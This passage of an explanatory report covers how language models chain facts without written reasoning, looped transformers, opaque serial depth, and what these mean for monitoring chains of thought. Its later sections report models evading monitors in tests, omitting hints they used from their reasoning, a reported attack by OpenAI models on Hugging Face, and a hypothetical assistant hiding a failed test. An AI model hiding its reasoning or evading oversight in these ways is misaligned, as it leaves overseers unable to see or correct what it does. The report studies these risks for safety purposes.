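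Yao and colleagues found that the need for data persisted in larger versions of GPT-2, up to 770 million parameters, and in versions that had already learned ordinary English. If the solvable chain length depends on the number of worked combinations in the training text, each added hop multiplies the data required by a constant factor. At a factor of ten per hop, a developer who doubled such text every year would add one hop about every 3.3 years. With a curriculum, the data required a little more than doubles with each hop, so the same developer would add one about every 14 months. Both rates are far slower than the 2.7-fold annual growth in solvable chain length implied by combining the log-odds trend with the rule that every join succeeds equally often.

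This arithmetic is probably too pessimistic for commercial models, because they seem to learn something more general than the small network did. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers most questions like "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus this person's age at death?", though such questions hardly ever appear in text. The tenfold figure comes from a world with random links between people, where learning one combination doesn't help the network with any other.

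Yao and colleagues also examined how the successful network worked by swapping internal states between questions that differed in a single bridge entity. Swapping the first bridge entity had its largest effect in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth in higher layers. So without shortcuts, a network can learn to resolve four hops in order, a pattern that Liu and colleagues did not find in Llama 3.

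They also proved that, in the worst case, the number of layers needed must grow in proportion to the length of the chain, provided that the network attends to the same words whatever the starting entity is. The constant of proportionality is too small to matter in practice. For a network of this size using 32-bit numbers, the formula doesn't require a second layer until the chain passes about 2.4 million hops.

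### Facts that never served as a second hop

Both the amount of composed text and the facts that appear in it matter. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial world, 5% of the 40,000 facts never appeared in a two-hop example. The network could use these facts for the first hop of a new question but not for the second.

To test their explanation that the upper layers had never learned to look up these facts, they continued training only those layers. They presented the missing 5% of facts in the form in which a bridge entity arrives from the lower layers, and added no two-hop examples. Accuracy on the previously failing questions rose substantially. The network already had the layers and knowledge it needed, but lacked training in using those facts at that depth.

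This predicts uneven progress for larger models of the same design. A country's capital appears very often in sentences that refer to the country indirectly, so the upper layers get plenty of training in recalling it that way. The number of counties in Nebraska, however, appears mostly in sentences that name Nebraska. A bigger model trained on the same text would store that number more firmly but get no more training in recalling it from a bridge entity. This pattern is consistent with the gap between country and year questions in SOCRATES.

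### Predicting every word

Most controlled studies train the network only on the answer to each question, while developers train language models to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. They created two separate worlds of 500 entities and 5,000 facts each. They trained the network on every fact from both worlds, written as simple sentences, but on two-hop sentences from the first world only, then tested it on two-hop questions about the second.

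A standard eight-layer network never got more than 1.2% of these questions right, whichever way Zhang and Chen trained it. Two existing designs that reuse their layers did no better. More examples might have helped, since the training text had only two two-hop sentences for each fact of the first world, compared with about seven in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. However, doubling the number did not improve the results.

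Zhang and Chen therefore built a design that runs the same layers twice and passes the bridge entity to the second run as if the user had typed it. When they trained it only on answers, two of its three versions averaged 99% to 100%. Training on every token lowered all three versions' scores.

In the first version, the position that works out the bridge entity must also predict the next word. Zhang and Chen's artificial language uses the word order "Ann's mother's birthplace is", so the position at "mother's" should hold the mother's name, but ordinary training pushes it to predict the relation "birthplace". This version scored zero. When Zhang and Chen removed that one prediction from training on two-hop sentences, all four runs learned to answer the questions, peaking at 93% on average, but lost nearly all of this ability as training continued.

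Another version works out the bridge entity in a separate part of the network that never has to predict a word. Its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and ended at 49%. During the decline, the network could still recall every single fact of the second world, and in 17 of 18 runs it still found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. Inserting the correct bridge entity by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points. The loss therefore occurred in the second lookup. Zhang and Chen prevented this loss in one setting by not training on the other words of the two-hop sentences, but they don't know how those words cause it.

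The results come from very small networks and a single sentence pattern, but they weaken the assumption that more training always helps. With more training, a model could keep a perfect single-fact score while getting worse at combining facts. Opus 4.5's behavior is consistent with this, since it knows almost every individual fact in the January test but chains them less well than Opus 4. Many other things may have changed between the two models, though, and nobody has shown that further training on ordinary text caused the difference.

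### Following links in the prompt

A model does not need stored knowledge of the facts if the prompt supplies them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The prompt, about 100 tokens long, gave the birth years of three people, matched each of three others to one of them with the same birth year, and asked when one of the matched people was born. The model had to answer with the year straight away.

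Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%, and nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text mostly removed this advantage. The same models were almost perfect at repeating a birth year that the prompt stated directly. So the difficulty was in following the link, even though the task didn't require recalling any fact from training.

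These were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Allen-Zhu argues that this later training may come too late to teach the skill, and recommends mixing simple two-hop examples into the training text early on. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that training on simple chains makes longer ones easier to learn.

Today's leading models, which are larger, have this skill. Opus 4.5 followed more than 75% of the four-hop chains when the January researcher supplied the facts as tables. It differs from Allen-Zhu's models in size, training text and later training, so this comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

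The table test shows that Opus 4.5 has enough layers for four dependent steps when each step is a simple match. It may not have enough for four recalls from memory, because finding a fact in the parameters probably takes more layers than copying an entry from a table. But the small network of Yao and colleagues made four recalls from memory in 12 layers with perfect accuracy, so the four-hop failures of much deeper commercial models are unlikely to come from a shortage of layers alone.

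Storage may be part of what limits recall chains. Zhang and Chen point out that a network whose layers have different weights can't reuse the first hop's lookup for the second, so it needs another copy of each fact in a later layer. A four-hop chain could then need the relevant facts at four different depths. Yao and colleagues' network had to store only about 8,000 facts and had room for the copies, but a commercial model would have to store much of its knowledge several times. If this is right, a larger model of the same design has room for longer chains, but it will store the extra copies only where they help it predict its training text.

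Filler tokens are another hint that the number of layers is not the only limit. They add no layers, yet they nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's 3-hop score, so at least some of the chains it failed without filler must have fit within its existing layers.

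## What would more layers or looped layers change?

Each lookup in a chain has to happen in a later layer than the one before, so the number of layers limits how long a chain a model can be trained to follow, even if today's models fail well before that limit. A developer can raise the limit by adding layers or by running the same layers several times.

### Opaque serial depth

Layer counts are awkward for comparing designs because a layer in one design may do much more than a layer in another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step.

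To make this exact, they treat a network as a circuit, in which numbers flow along wires through simple gates. A gate may add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a simple function to one. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network f with S parameters is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size:

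Depth(f) = min over circuits C of size polynomial in S of (longest path in C).

The size limit excludes a giant table that lists the right output for every possible input. The user then marks the points that count as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the prompt and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next, which for an ordinary model is the depth of a single forward pass.

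Suppose a toy network has one input, two layers of four neurons, and one output. Each neuron in the lower layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which makes 2 operations in sequence. Each neuron in the upper layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 operation), adds them in pairs (2) and applies a function (1), which makes 4. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3. The longest path has 9 operations.

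Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest prompt each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Bound per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

Within this family, the measure is roughly proportional to the number of layers, and prompt length barely affects it. For the 27B model, the formula is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a prompt of T tokens, so adding 300 filler tokens to a 1,000-token prompt adds fewer than 8 operations.

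These figures are upper bounds because nobody can search all possible circuits for the shallowest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured the circuit that the model's own arithmetic defines, after simplifying it by hand. Their automatic calculator, which misses some of these simplifications, gives 14,856 for the same 27B model. A better rearrangement of the circuit might bring the depth below 11,662.

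Even the true minimum would not predict how many hops a model can make. It measures the longest sequence of operations the design permits, but a single hop probably uses several layers' worth of operations, and training has to arrange the hops in the right order. The bound for Gemma 3 27B is 2.6 times the bound for the 1B model, but the larger model can't necessarily follow chains 2.6 times as long. The bound is more useful for ruling tasks out, because a model can't do a task that needs more dependent operations than the bound allows unless there is an interpretable step in between.

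Some researchers have proposed models that feed their last internal state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. If people can't interpret those states, 100 such steps multiply the depth by 100 by this measure, to more than a million operations for a model like Gemma 3 27B. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, probably have less depth than ordinary ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for an example with about 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B using the same calculator. Much of that difference comes from the layer count, though, because the example has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

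### Adding ordinary layers

Extra layers could help multi-hop recall by giving the model more room to look up the next fact after it finds the bridge entity, and more places to store a second copy of a fact. But developers have added layers slowly, as the published configurations of some large open models show.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 48 |
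| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 70 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 126 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 61 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 61 |

Kimi K2 has more than 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only 27% more layers. The deepest model in the table is neither the largest nor the newest. If the leading commercial models resemble these, extra depth explains little of the rise in 2-hop scores from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. Developers could then still add layers, though doubling the layers at the same width roughly doubles the parameters and the computation for each token.

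Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained a 28-layer model with 730 million parameters and a 112-layer model with 2.9 billion on the same 336 billion tokens. The deeper model scored 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 29% for the shallower one. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 39% compared with 25%. The comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the deeper model also had four times as many parameters in which to store facts.

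Training may also fail to use the extra layers. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave small models the links of a 16-point ring in shuffled order and asked which point lies a given number of steps, up to 15, from a starting point. At their standard learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each training step, no ordinary model of 2 to 32 layers learned the task. At a lower rate, the 32-layer model learned it in four of five runs. When that model answered a four-step question, none of the intermediate points was readable in the first 25 layers, and all of them appeared, together with the answer, in the five layers from 26 to 30.

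### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens add almost no depth, yet they raise the scores of many recent models. Brauer and colleagues examined what the extra positions do in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the position that produces the answer puts up to about 16% of its attention on the question at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3% or 4%, and between 13% and 18% went to the filler. The filler positions read the question and one another, so they relay information from the question to the answer.

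When the question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, one number was readable mainly in the first few filler positions and the other in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model was right, but was missing when it was wrong, even though both numbers were still present. So filler let the two lookups happen in separate positions, which seems to be most useful for facts that don't depend on each other. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task rose only from 21% to 24%. On a 2-hop question about the last letter of a city's name, where the model first has to identify the city, accuracy rose from 61% to 70%.

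Extra positions can also help with a chain by holding intermediate results. Zhang and Chen found earlier that a position does badly at working out a bridge entity if it also has to predict the next word. A position inside a row of dots only has to predict another dot, which leaves its internal state free for the intermediate result. Brauer and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they did show that the stored results affect the answer. When they copied the internal states at the filler positions from a run on one system of equations into a run on another, the first system's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th among the second run's candidate tokens.

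Accuracy rises with the length of the filler, then levels off and eventually falls. A curve that includes filler therefore includes a one-time gain, unless developers train models to use filler better. The benefit also depends on the model. Qwen3 480B gained a little on the letter task and nothing on the additions.

Models that produce their own dots are still limited by their number of layers. Each new forward pass starts from the bottom layer, where its only new input is another dot. It can also use earlier internal states, but only in layers at or above the one where the model computed them. A fact stored only in a low layer therefore stays out of reach once the chain has moved above it.

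### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer runs its input through a block of layers, such as eight, then feeds the output back through the same block a set number of times before predicting the next token. Every loop uses the same parameters. Eight layers run three times do as much computation as 24 ordinary layers and allow as many dependent steps, but they need memory for only eight layers of parameters.

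An ordinary model also returns to the bottom layer when it writes a chain of thought, but it feeds back only a written token each time. A looped model feeds back the internal state at every position, which holds thousands of numbers that no reader sees.

Suppose a model is given the 3-hop question "On what day of the month was the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the age at which Tesla died) born?" Suppose also that it stores each fact once, with ages at death in layer 6, prize winners in layer 4 and birthdays in layer 2.

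| Loop | Layer that makes progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Tesla died at 86 |
| 2 | 4 | Wole Soyinka won in 1986 |
| 3 | 2 | Soyinka was born on the 13th |

An ordinary 24-layer model that stored the same facts in the same three layers would fail. It would retrieve 86 at layer 6, above the only layer that stores the prize winners, and its remaining 18 layers would contain none of the facts it still needed. It could succeed only if it also stored the winners above layer 6 and the birthdays above that.

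The number of loops needed depends on which layers hold the facts. If the ages were in layer 2, the winners in layer 4 and the birthdays in layer 6, one loop would be enough. If the facts are scattered at random, each new lookup has about an even chance of needing another loop, so an n-hop chain needs about (n + 1) / 2 loops on average and n at worst. A fixed number of loops therefore limits the length of the chain, as a fixed number of layers does, but less tightly.

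### Small looped networks and stored facts

The clearest evidence that looping helps comes from small networks trained from scratch on artificial facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) used a world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, and left 5% of those facts out of every 2-hop training question. The looped networks ran a block of four layers two, four or eight times.

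As in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary network, here with eight layers, got none of these questions right. A four-layer block run twice, which does the same amount of computation, learned to answer them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and a version with four loops needed about 2,000. The eight-layer network and the block run twice had the same depth, so the difference between them came from reusing the parameters. The ordinary network's upper layers had no copy of the fact, but the looped network could use the same copy again on its second pass.

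Kohli and colleagues then tested longer chains in a smaller world of 200 entities and 2,000 facts. They started with 2-hop questions and added a hop each time the network reached 95% accuracy. Networks with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and those with seven or eight loops learned up to 16. That is about two hops per loop, matching the rough rule above. But the rule gives an average, so the networks must have done somewhat better than it to reach 95% accuracy, perhaps by storing some facts in more than one of their four layers.

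One looped network needed 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, but then reached 19 hops with very few more. Once it had learned to use the loop, longer chains mostly required repeating it. The ordinary networks of Yao and colleagues needed many more training questions for each extra hop.

A looped network can also run more loops after training than during it. All the networks did badly on chains longer than those they had learned when they ran only the trained number of loops. With extra loops, the network trained with six loops handled chains of up to 17 hops, and the one trained with eight handled up to 24. This worked only for networks trained with more than four loops, and running more than about 15 loops didn't help further. Past a certain point, each extra loop makes the network less confident in the right answer, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

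*Inside the Loop* compares a looped model, which runs a four-layer block eight times, with an ordinary 32-layer model that has eight times as many parameters. The looped model solved the 16-point ring in all five runs at the learning rate where the ordinary model always failed. Its intermediate points became readable one after another, a few layers apart. On a 32-point ring, though, it followed six steps in one of three runs and no more than one step in the others, while the ordinary model never got past one step. The prompt supplies the links, so this task tests how well a model follows a chain, not how well it recalls facts.

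### When stored facts become usable

In a network that has to store many facts, a single lookup can take more than one loop. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained networks with an 11-layer block on biographies of invented people. They measured how much information about a person's birth city, university, employer, major and birth date a simple decoder could recover from the network's internal state after each loop, and noted when this reached 95% of its final amount.

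| People in the training data | Loops needed, out of 4 | Loops needed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

All the networks ended up recalling the facts almost equally well, but the fuller ones took longer to retrieve them. The networks with eight loops also took nearly twice as many loops as those with four, so they seem to have spread retrieval over the loops available. If the same thing happened in a language model, a model that used nearly all its loops to recall one fact would have few or no loops left for the next hop.

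Looping doesn't have to cause this delay. The networks in the table were trained only on the prediction after the last loop. When Massoli and colleagues trained them on the prediction after every loop and gave each loop its own output step, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. Ordinary networks of the same depth needed 81% to 88% of their layers to reach half of the final amount of readable information, while the looped networks needed 23% to 65% of their loops.

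Massoli and colleagues also examined networks trained by Kohli and colleagues, and found that the intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain. To check that the networks relied on these entities, they replaced the part of the internal state representing one of them. The later entities and the final answer changed to match the replacement. When the replacement came from a different chain that had reached the same entity, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. Such a network can therefore answer a ten-hop question by following the chain, with no sign of a shortcut.

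### Chains much longer than those in training

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied why looped networks eventually fail. They trained two designs, each with a three-layer block, on chains of up to 11 hops and tested them on longer chains. One design rereads the question at every loop and keeps the current entity in one place, overwriting it after each hop. The other, taken from Kohli and colleagues, reads the question once and passes the entity from one position to the next.

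Both designs went somewhat beyond 11 hops and then broke down, because the internal states that carry the chain got worse with each repetition. In the overwriting design, the chance of getting the next hop right was 5.5% between hops 12 and 19 of a 29-hop question. When Liang and colleagues replaced the internal state at the answer position with one from a shorter version of the same question, that chance rose to 83.6%. In the other design, the network's highest probability for the right entity fell from 0.98 at hop 5 to 0.71 at hop 16.

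A decoder can also identify an entity after the entity has stopped being useful to the network. Liang and colleagues passed an early entity from the second design through extra loops. A decoder still identified it correctly 97% of the time, but the network's score for the next hop fell from 0.65 to 0.04. It is therefore risky to treat the number of entities a decoder finds as the number of hops the network can make.

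Neither design reliably recovered from a mistake, so errors accumulate with each hop, as in ordinary models. Looping can lower the error rate without eliminating it. If each hop fails 2% of the time, 82% of 10-hop chains succeed, but only 55% of 30-hop chains do. Liang and colleagues found that the error rate can also grow along the chain, which makes accuracy fall faster.

### Full language models that loop

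The networks described so far learned only artificial facts or rules, and Kohli and colleagues trained theirs only on the final answer to each question. When Zhang and Chen trained on every token instead, two existing looped designs did no better than an ordinary network. The most impressive result for small looped networks may therefore depend on a kind of training that commercial models don't receive.

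In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built two real language models of this type, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 7.7 trillion tokens with four loops. The smaller one runs a 24-layer block four times, so its forward pass is as deep as that of an ordinary 96-layer model. On most benchmarks, the two matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

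Zhu and colleagues used small networks to find the source of the advantage. Networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops, but looped networks were much better at combining what they had stored. On arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, solved without writing anything down, a three-layer block run four times scored 92%, compared with 35% for an ordinary 12-layer network. Zhu and colleagues also repeated Yao and colleagues' 3-hop experiment and found that networks with more loops needed fewer training questions to learn the task.

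Running Ouro for more loops than it was trained with did not extend its abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the smaller model scored 41% after one loop, 67% after four and 64% after eight. A version of the larger model that writes out its reasoning fell from 76% at four loops to 39% at eight on olympiad problems. The low scores after one loop don't show what a model without loops could do, because Ouro wasn't trained to produce its final answer that early.

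Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison with separately trained models, and also found that looping helps reasoning more than knowledge. Their best simple loop ran eight ordinary layers, then a 12-layer block eight times, then eight more ordinary layers, which gave 112 layers of computation from 28 layers of parameters.

| Benchmark | 28 ordinary layers | Looped, 28 stored layers | 112 ordinary layers |
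|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 29% | 62% | 64% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 13% | 33% | 48% |
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 25% | 29% | 39% |

Looping gave 94% of the GSM8K gain from moving to the 112-layer model, but only 25% of the TriviaQA gain. This fits the finding that loops don't add storage. It also suggests that a looped model would do best on chains of well-known facts, where combining the facts is harder than recalling them.

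None of these benchmarks measures latent recall of natural facts, and models usually write out their work on the mathematics tests. Some evidence also suggests that large looped models don't always work through a chain one loop at a time. Sesodia and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues (2025) that found little sign of step-by-step reasoning across the loops of Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Looped language models are clearly feasible, but it is less clear that they can recall chains as long as the small networks can.

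### Is GPT-6 Astra looped?

The researcher who compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol calls Astra a looped transformer but gives no technical source. The researcher also writes that Astra's serial depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that OpenAI attributes Astra's gains to greater intelligence, not to recurrence or training against written reasoning. OpenAI's explanation could be true whether or not Astra has loops. Looping is therefore a hypothesis about Astra, and even if Astra is looped, looping may not have caused the jump in scores.

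The argument for the hypothesis is that Astra can follow chains of four or five hops that Sol could not, although its depth has apparently grown little since GPT-4. The researcher, who became more inclined to believe the hypothesis after the test, notes that a loop gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact from its early layers and passes on far more information than one written token could. Kohli and colleagues' results show that this is possible without extra depth.

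Several other changes could have produced the same scores. Astra may have trained on more text that combines facts, or on questions it had to answer immediately. With more training questions alone, Yao and colleagues' ordinary network mastered four-hop chains quite suddenly. Astra may also store facts more firmly, or hold more copies of them in its upper layers. The size of the jump is also uncertain because the questions were hand-picked. Gemini 3 Pro had a large lead over Opus 4.5 on chained lookups too, which can be explained without a new architecture.

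The hypotheses make slightly different predictions. If Astra loops, it should be able to use a fact as a second hop even if the fact rarely served as one in training, because every loop can use the same copy. Its scores on obscure links, such as the number of counties in a state, should then be close to its scores on familiar ones, provided it knows both facts when asked directly. If the gain came from more combined text, familiar links should have improved first. A model that chooses its number of loops for each token might also take longer to answer harder questions, although ordinary variation in server speed could hide the difference. These tests are indirect, and although anyone can check the layers of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V3, a clear answer for Astra would have to come from OpenAI.

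### What a new design does to a fitted curve

A trend line through past scores assumes that whatever raised them will keep changing at a similar rate. In ordinary models, those factors are some mixture of size, training text and a slowly changing number of layers. Looping adds another factor. Every earlier model ran its layers only once, so the old scores contain no information about the effect of looping.

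Suppose ordinary models reliably followed chains of one, two and three hops in three successive years, and a looped model follows five in the fourth. If looping gives a single boost and the old trend then resumes, the next model will follow six. If gains continue at two hops a year, it will follow seven. If developers double the number of loops and the chain length doubles with it, it will follow ten. All three forecasts fit the same four scores, so choosing between them requires knowing how many loops later models use.

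Evidence from small networks suggests that looped layers would produce a jump in multi-hop recall followed by a slower rise. Once a network learned to use its loops, the chains it could follow got longer very quickly, then stopped at a length that depended on the number of loops in training. More loops raise that length, but each one adds computation for every token, so developers can't keep doubling them for long. A forecast that doesn't anticipate looped models could therefore be far too low in the year one appears, and a forecast that extrapolates from the jump could be far too high a few years later.

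A better horizontal axis wouldn't solve the problem. Opaque serial depth is the natural choice because it describes a model's design directly and doesn't depend on release dates, but it is roughly the same for an ordinary eight-layer network and a four-layer block run twice. Only the looped network learned to answer the questions about facts it had never used in a chain.

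## What does a recall forecast say about reasoning that is not written out?

Latent recall is worth forecasting mainly because developers read models' written reasoning to find out what the models are trying to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, for example, lists among its safeguards the monitoring of everything such models do inside the company, including their chains of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) call reading chains of thought a unique opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave. They add that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, so developers should consider how their design decisions affect it.

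Written reasoning has already helped investigators. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank (cited in Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

Monitoring a model's chain of thought should work best on tasks that the model can't do without writing. If a task takes more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, some of the work has to appear in the chain of thought, where a person or another model can read it. If the whole task fits into one pass, the model may leave its reasoning out.

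### From recall chains to reasoning in general

The argument that connects multi-hop scores to monitoring has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning only for tasks that the model can't do without it.
2. Joining two known facts is so basic that a model unable to do it in a forward pass would also need written reasoning for many complex tasks.
3. Models are getting better at joining facts in a forward pass, and the improvement will continue.
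4. Therefore, overseers will be able to rely on written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks.

The second premise, from Balesni and colleagues, is about models that fail at two-hop recall. When models learn two-hop recall, developers lose one reason to think that complex tasks require written reasoning, but they don't gain evidence that models can do those tasks without it, just as learning to add doesn't make someone an accountant. For example, Astra made no errors on chained lookups up to ten hops long, but it failed most KenKen number grids when it had to answer immediately.

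The second premise is also doubtful for models that do fail. Opus 4.5 failed most 2-hop questions from memory but could follow much longer chains in its prompt, so a developer who treated its recall score as a limit on its unwritten reasoning would have underestimated it badly. Balesni and colleagues similarly warn that their experiments with invented facts, taken alone, could have wrongly persuaded developers that models must write down this kind of reasoning.

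The first premise is too strict in one way, because models often write down reasoning they could do silently. Redwood Research expects models to lose this habit much more easily once they no longer need the written steps. Developers also put some pressure on models to drop visible signs of bad intent, for example by changing the training after a monitor catches one.

In another way, the first premise is too generous, because reasoning that a model has to write may still mislead its readers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or an explanation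 of the result. The institute points to the risk that models from one family miss the same problems. In other tests, however, the written reasoning in some cases exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

The third premise now has support from outside the multi-hop tests. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts ordinary text more accurately. Developers lower perplexity whenever they build a better base model, so unwritten reasoning should improve even if nobody aims for it. This makes the direction of the trend more credible but doesn't help much in predicting its speed.

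### Unrelated facts and real tasks

A reader of Greenblatt's January post on multi-hop recall asked what danger these tests were meant to represent. A model that wanted to sabotage its developer's research would probably have seen the relevant facts together in training, so it would rarely need to connect unrelated facts, such as Tesla's age at death and the name of a Nobel laureate.

Greenblatt replied that models had been surprisingly bad at chaining facts, which might reflect a general weakness of a single forward pass. He conceded that it was unclear what multi-hop recall corresponds to in a scheming model. He expects that the information a misaligned model needs won't be in its prompt at the best moments to act, but that it will be much more closely associated than the facts in his test.

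The reply defends the test as a way to study how models work, but weakens it as an estimate of what they could do unnoticed. Models combine closely associated facts more easily, and facts in the prompt more easily still, so the recall score probably underestimates their unwritten reasoning on tasks that use such facts. For example, a coding assistant considering whether to hide a failed test needs to know that the test failed, that a reviewer will look only at the summary, and that the user wants to finish today. All three facts may be in the conversation, and no step requires recalling an obscure fact.

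Other kinds of unwritten reasoning share some of the difficulty of a recall chain, as a few results show.

| Unwritten task | Comparison with a recall chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Following links given in the prompt | Dependent steps, but no recall from memory | Opus 4.5: more than 75% at four hops |
| Adding two recalled numbers | Recall from memory, but the lookups are independent | Opus 4.5: 85.7% |
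| Solving a number grid | Dependent steps, plus choices that may need revising | Astra: 15% |
| Using a hint to pick an answer | Hardly any dependent steps | Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints but mentioned them only 25% of the time |

The last row comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Exame also describes. Researchers gave models hints about test questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time. Using a hint takes so little computation that the model never needed to write about it, and no multi-hop score would have revealed the omission. A recall forecast does not cover decisions of this kind, some of which may be harmful.

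Recall chains are more informative about long plans, in which each step depends on the one before. Redwood Research argues that the most worrying things a model could do undetected would require it to develop a strategy and revise it repeatedly. A model can consider many options in parallel, but it has to form a plan before it can revise it. Recall questions test whether a model can use an unstated result in a later step. They don't test whether it can compare possible steps and backtrack, as planning requires, because the question fixes the steps in advance.

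Some theory supports the claim that planning needs depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve the general problem of planning a series of choices whose outcomes are partly random. This result concerns how depth must grow with problem size. We can't infer from it how long a plan Astra could make in one pass, and short plans may well fit.

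### Astra's written reasoning

OpenAI states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It says Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, the company concludes that it needs ways of auditing models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

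A recall forecast bears only on a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought, which is different from its ability to control what it writes in one. A model might need to write out every step of a calculation and still be able to leave its motives out of the text. OpenAI studied the two abilities separately in November. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought.

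OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is roughly how well overseers can tell what a model is doing. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The researchers still expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

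People disagree about how much of this comes from architecture. Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the use of looped layers in Astra to keep its reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Several outside experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies could copy the design and take it much further.

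Companies that serve millions of requests also have a financial reason to prefer models that write out less reasoning, whatever the models' multi-hop scores. Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computation.

### Redwood's measure of depth

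Redwood Research wants companies to report a version of opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between readable steps. Depth depends on the design and the training plan, so a company can work it out before training the model, while multi-hop scores can be measured only afterwards.

Deciding which steps count as readable is the difficult part. Under Redwood Research's rule, a step counts if the model outputs text, code or other media that it first learned to produce by imitating media people can understand. Hidden states, newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens don't count. Neither do ordinary-looking tokens if developers trained the model to encode its internal states in them. A chain of thought that drifts into gibberish during ordinary training still counts, because nobody can predict such drift from the design.

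For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

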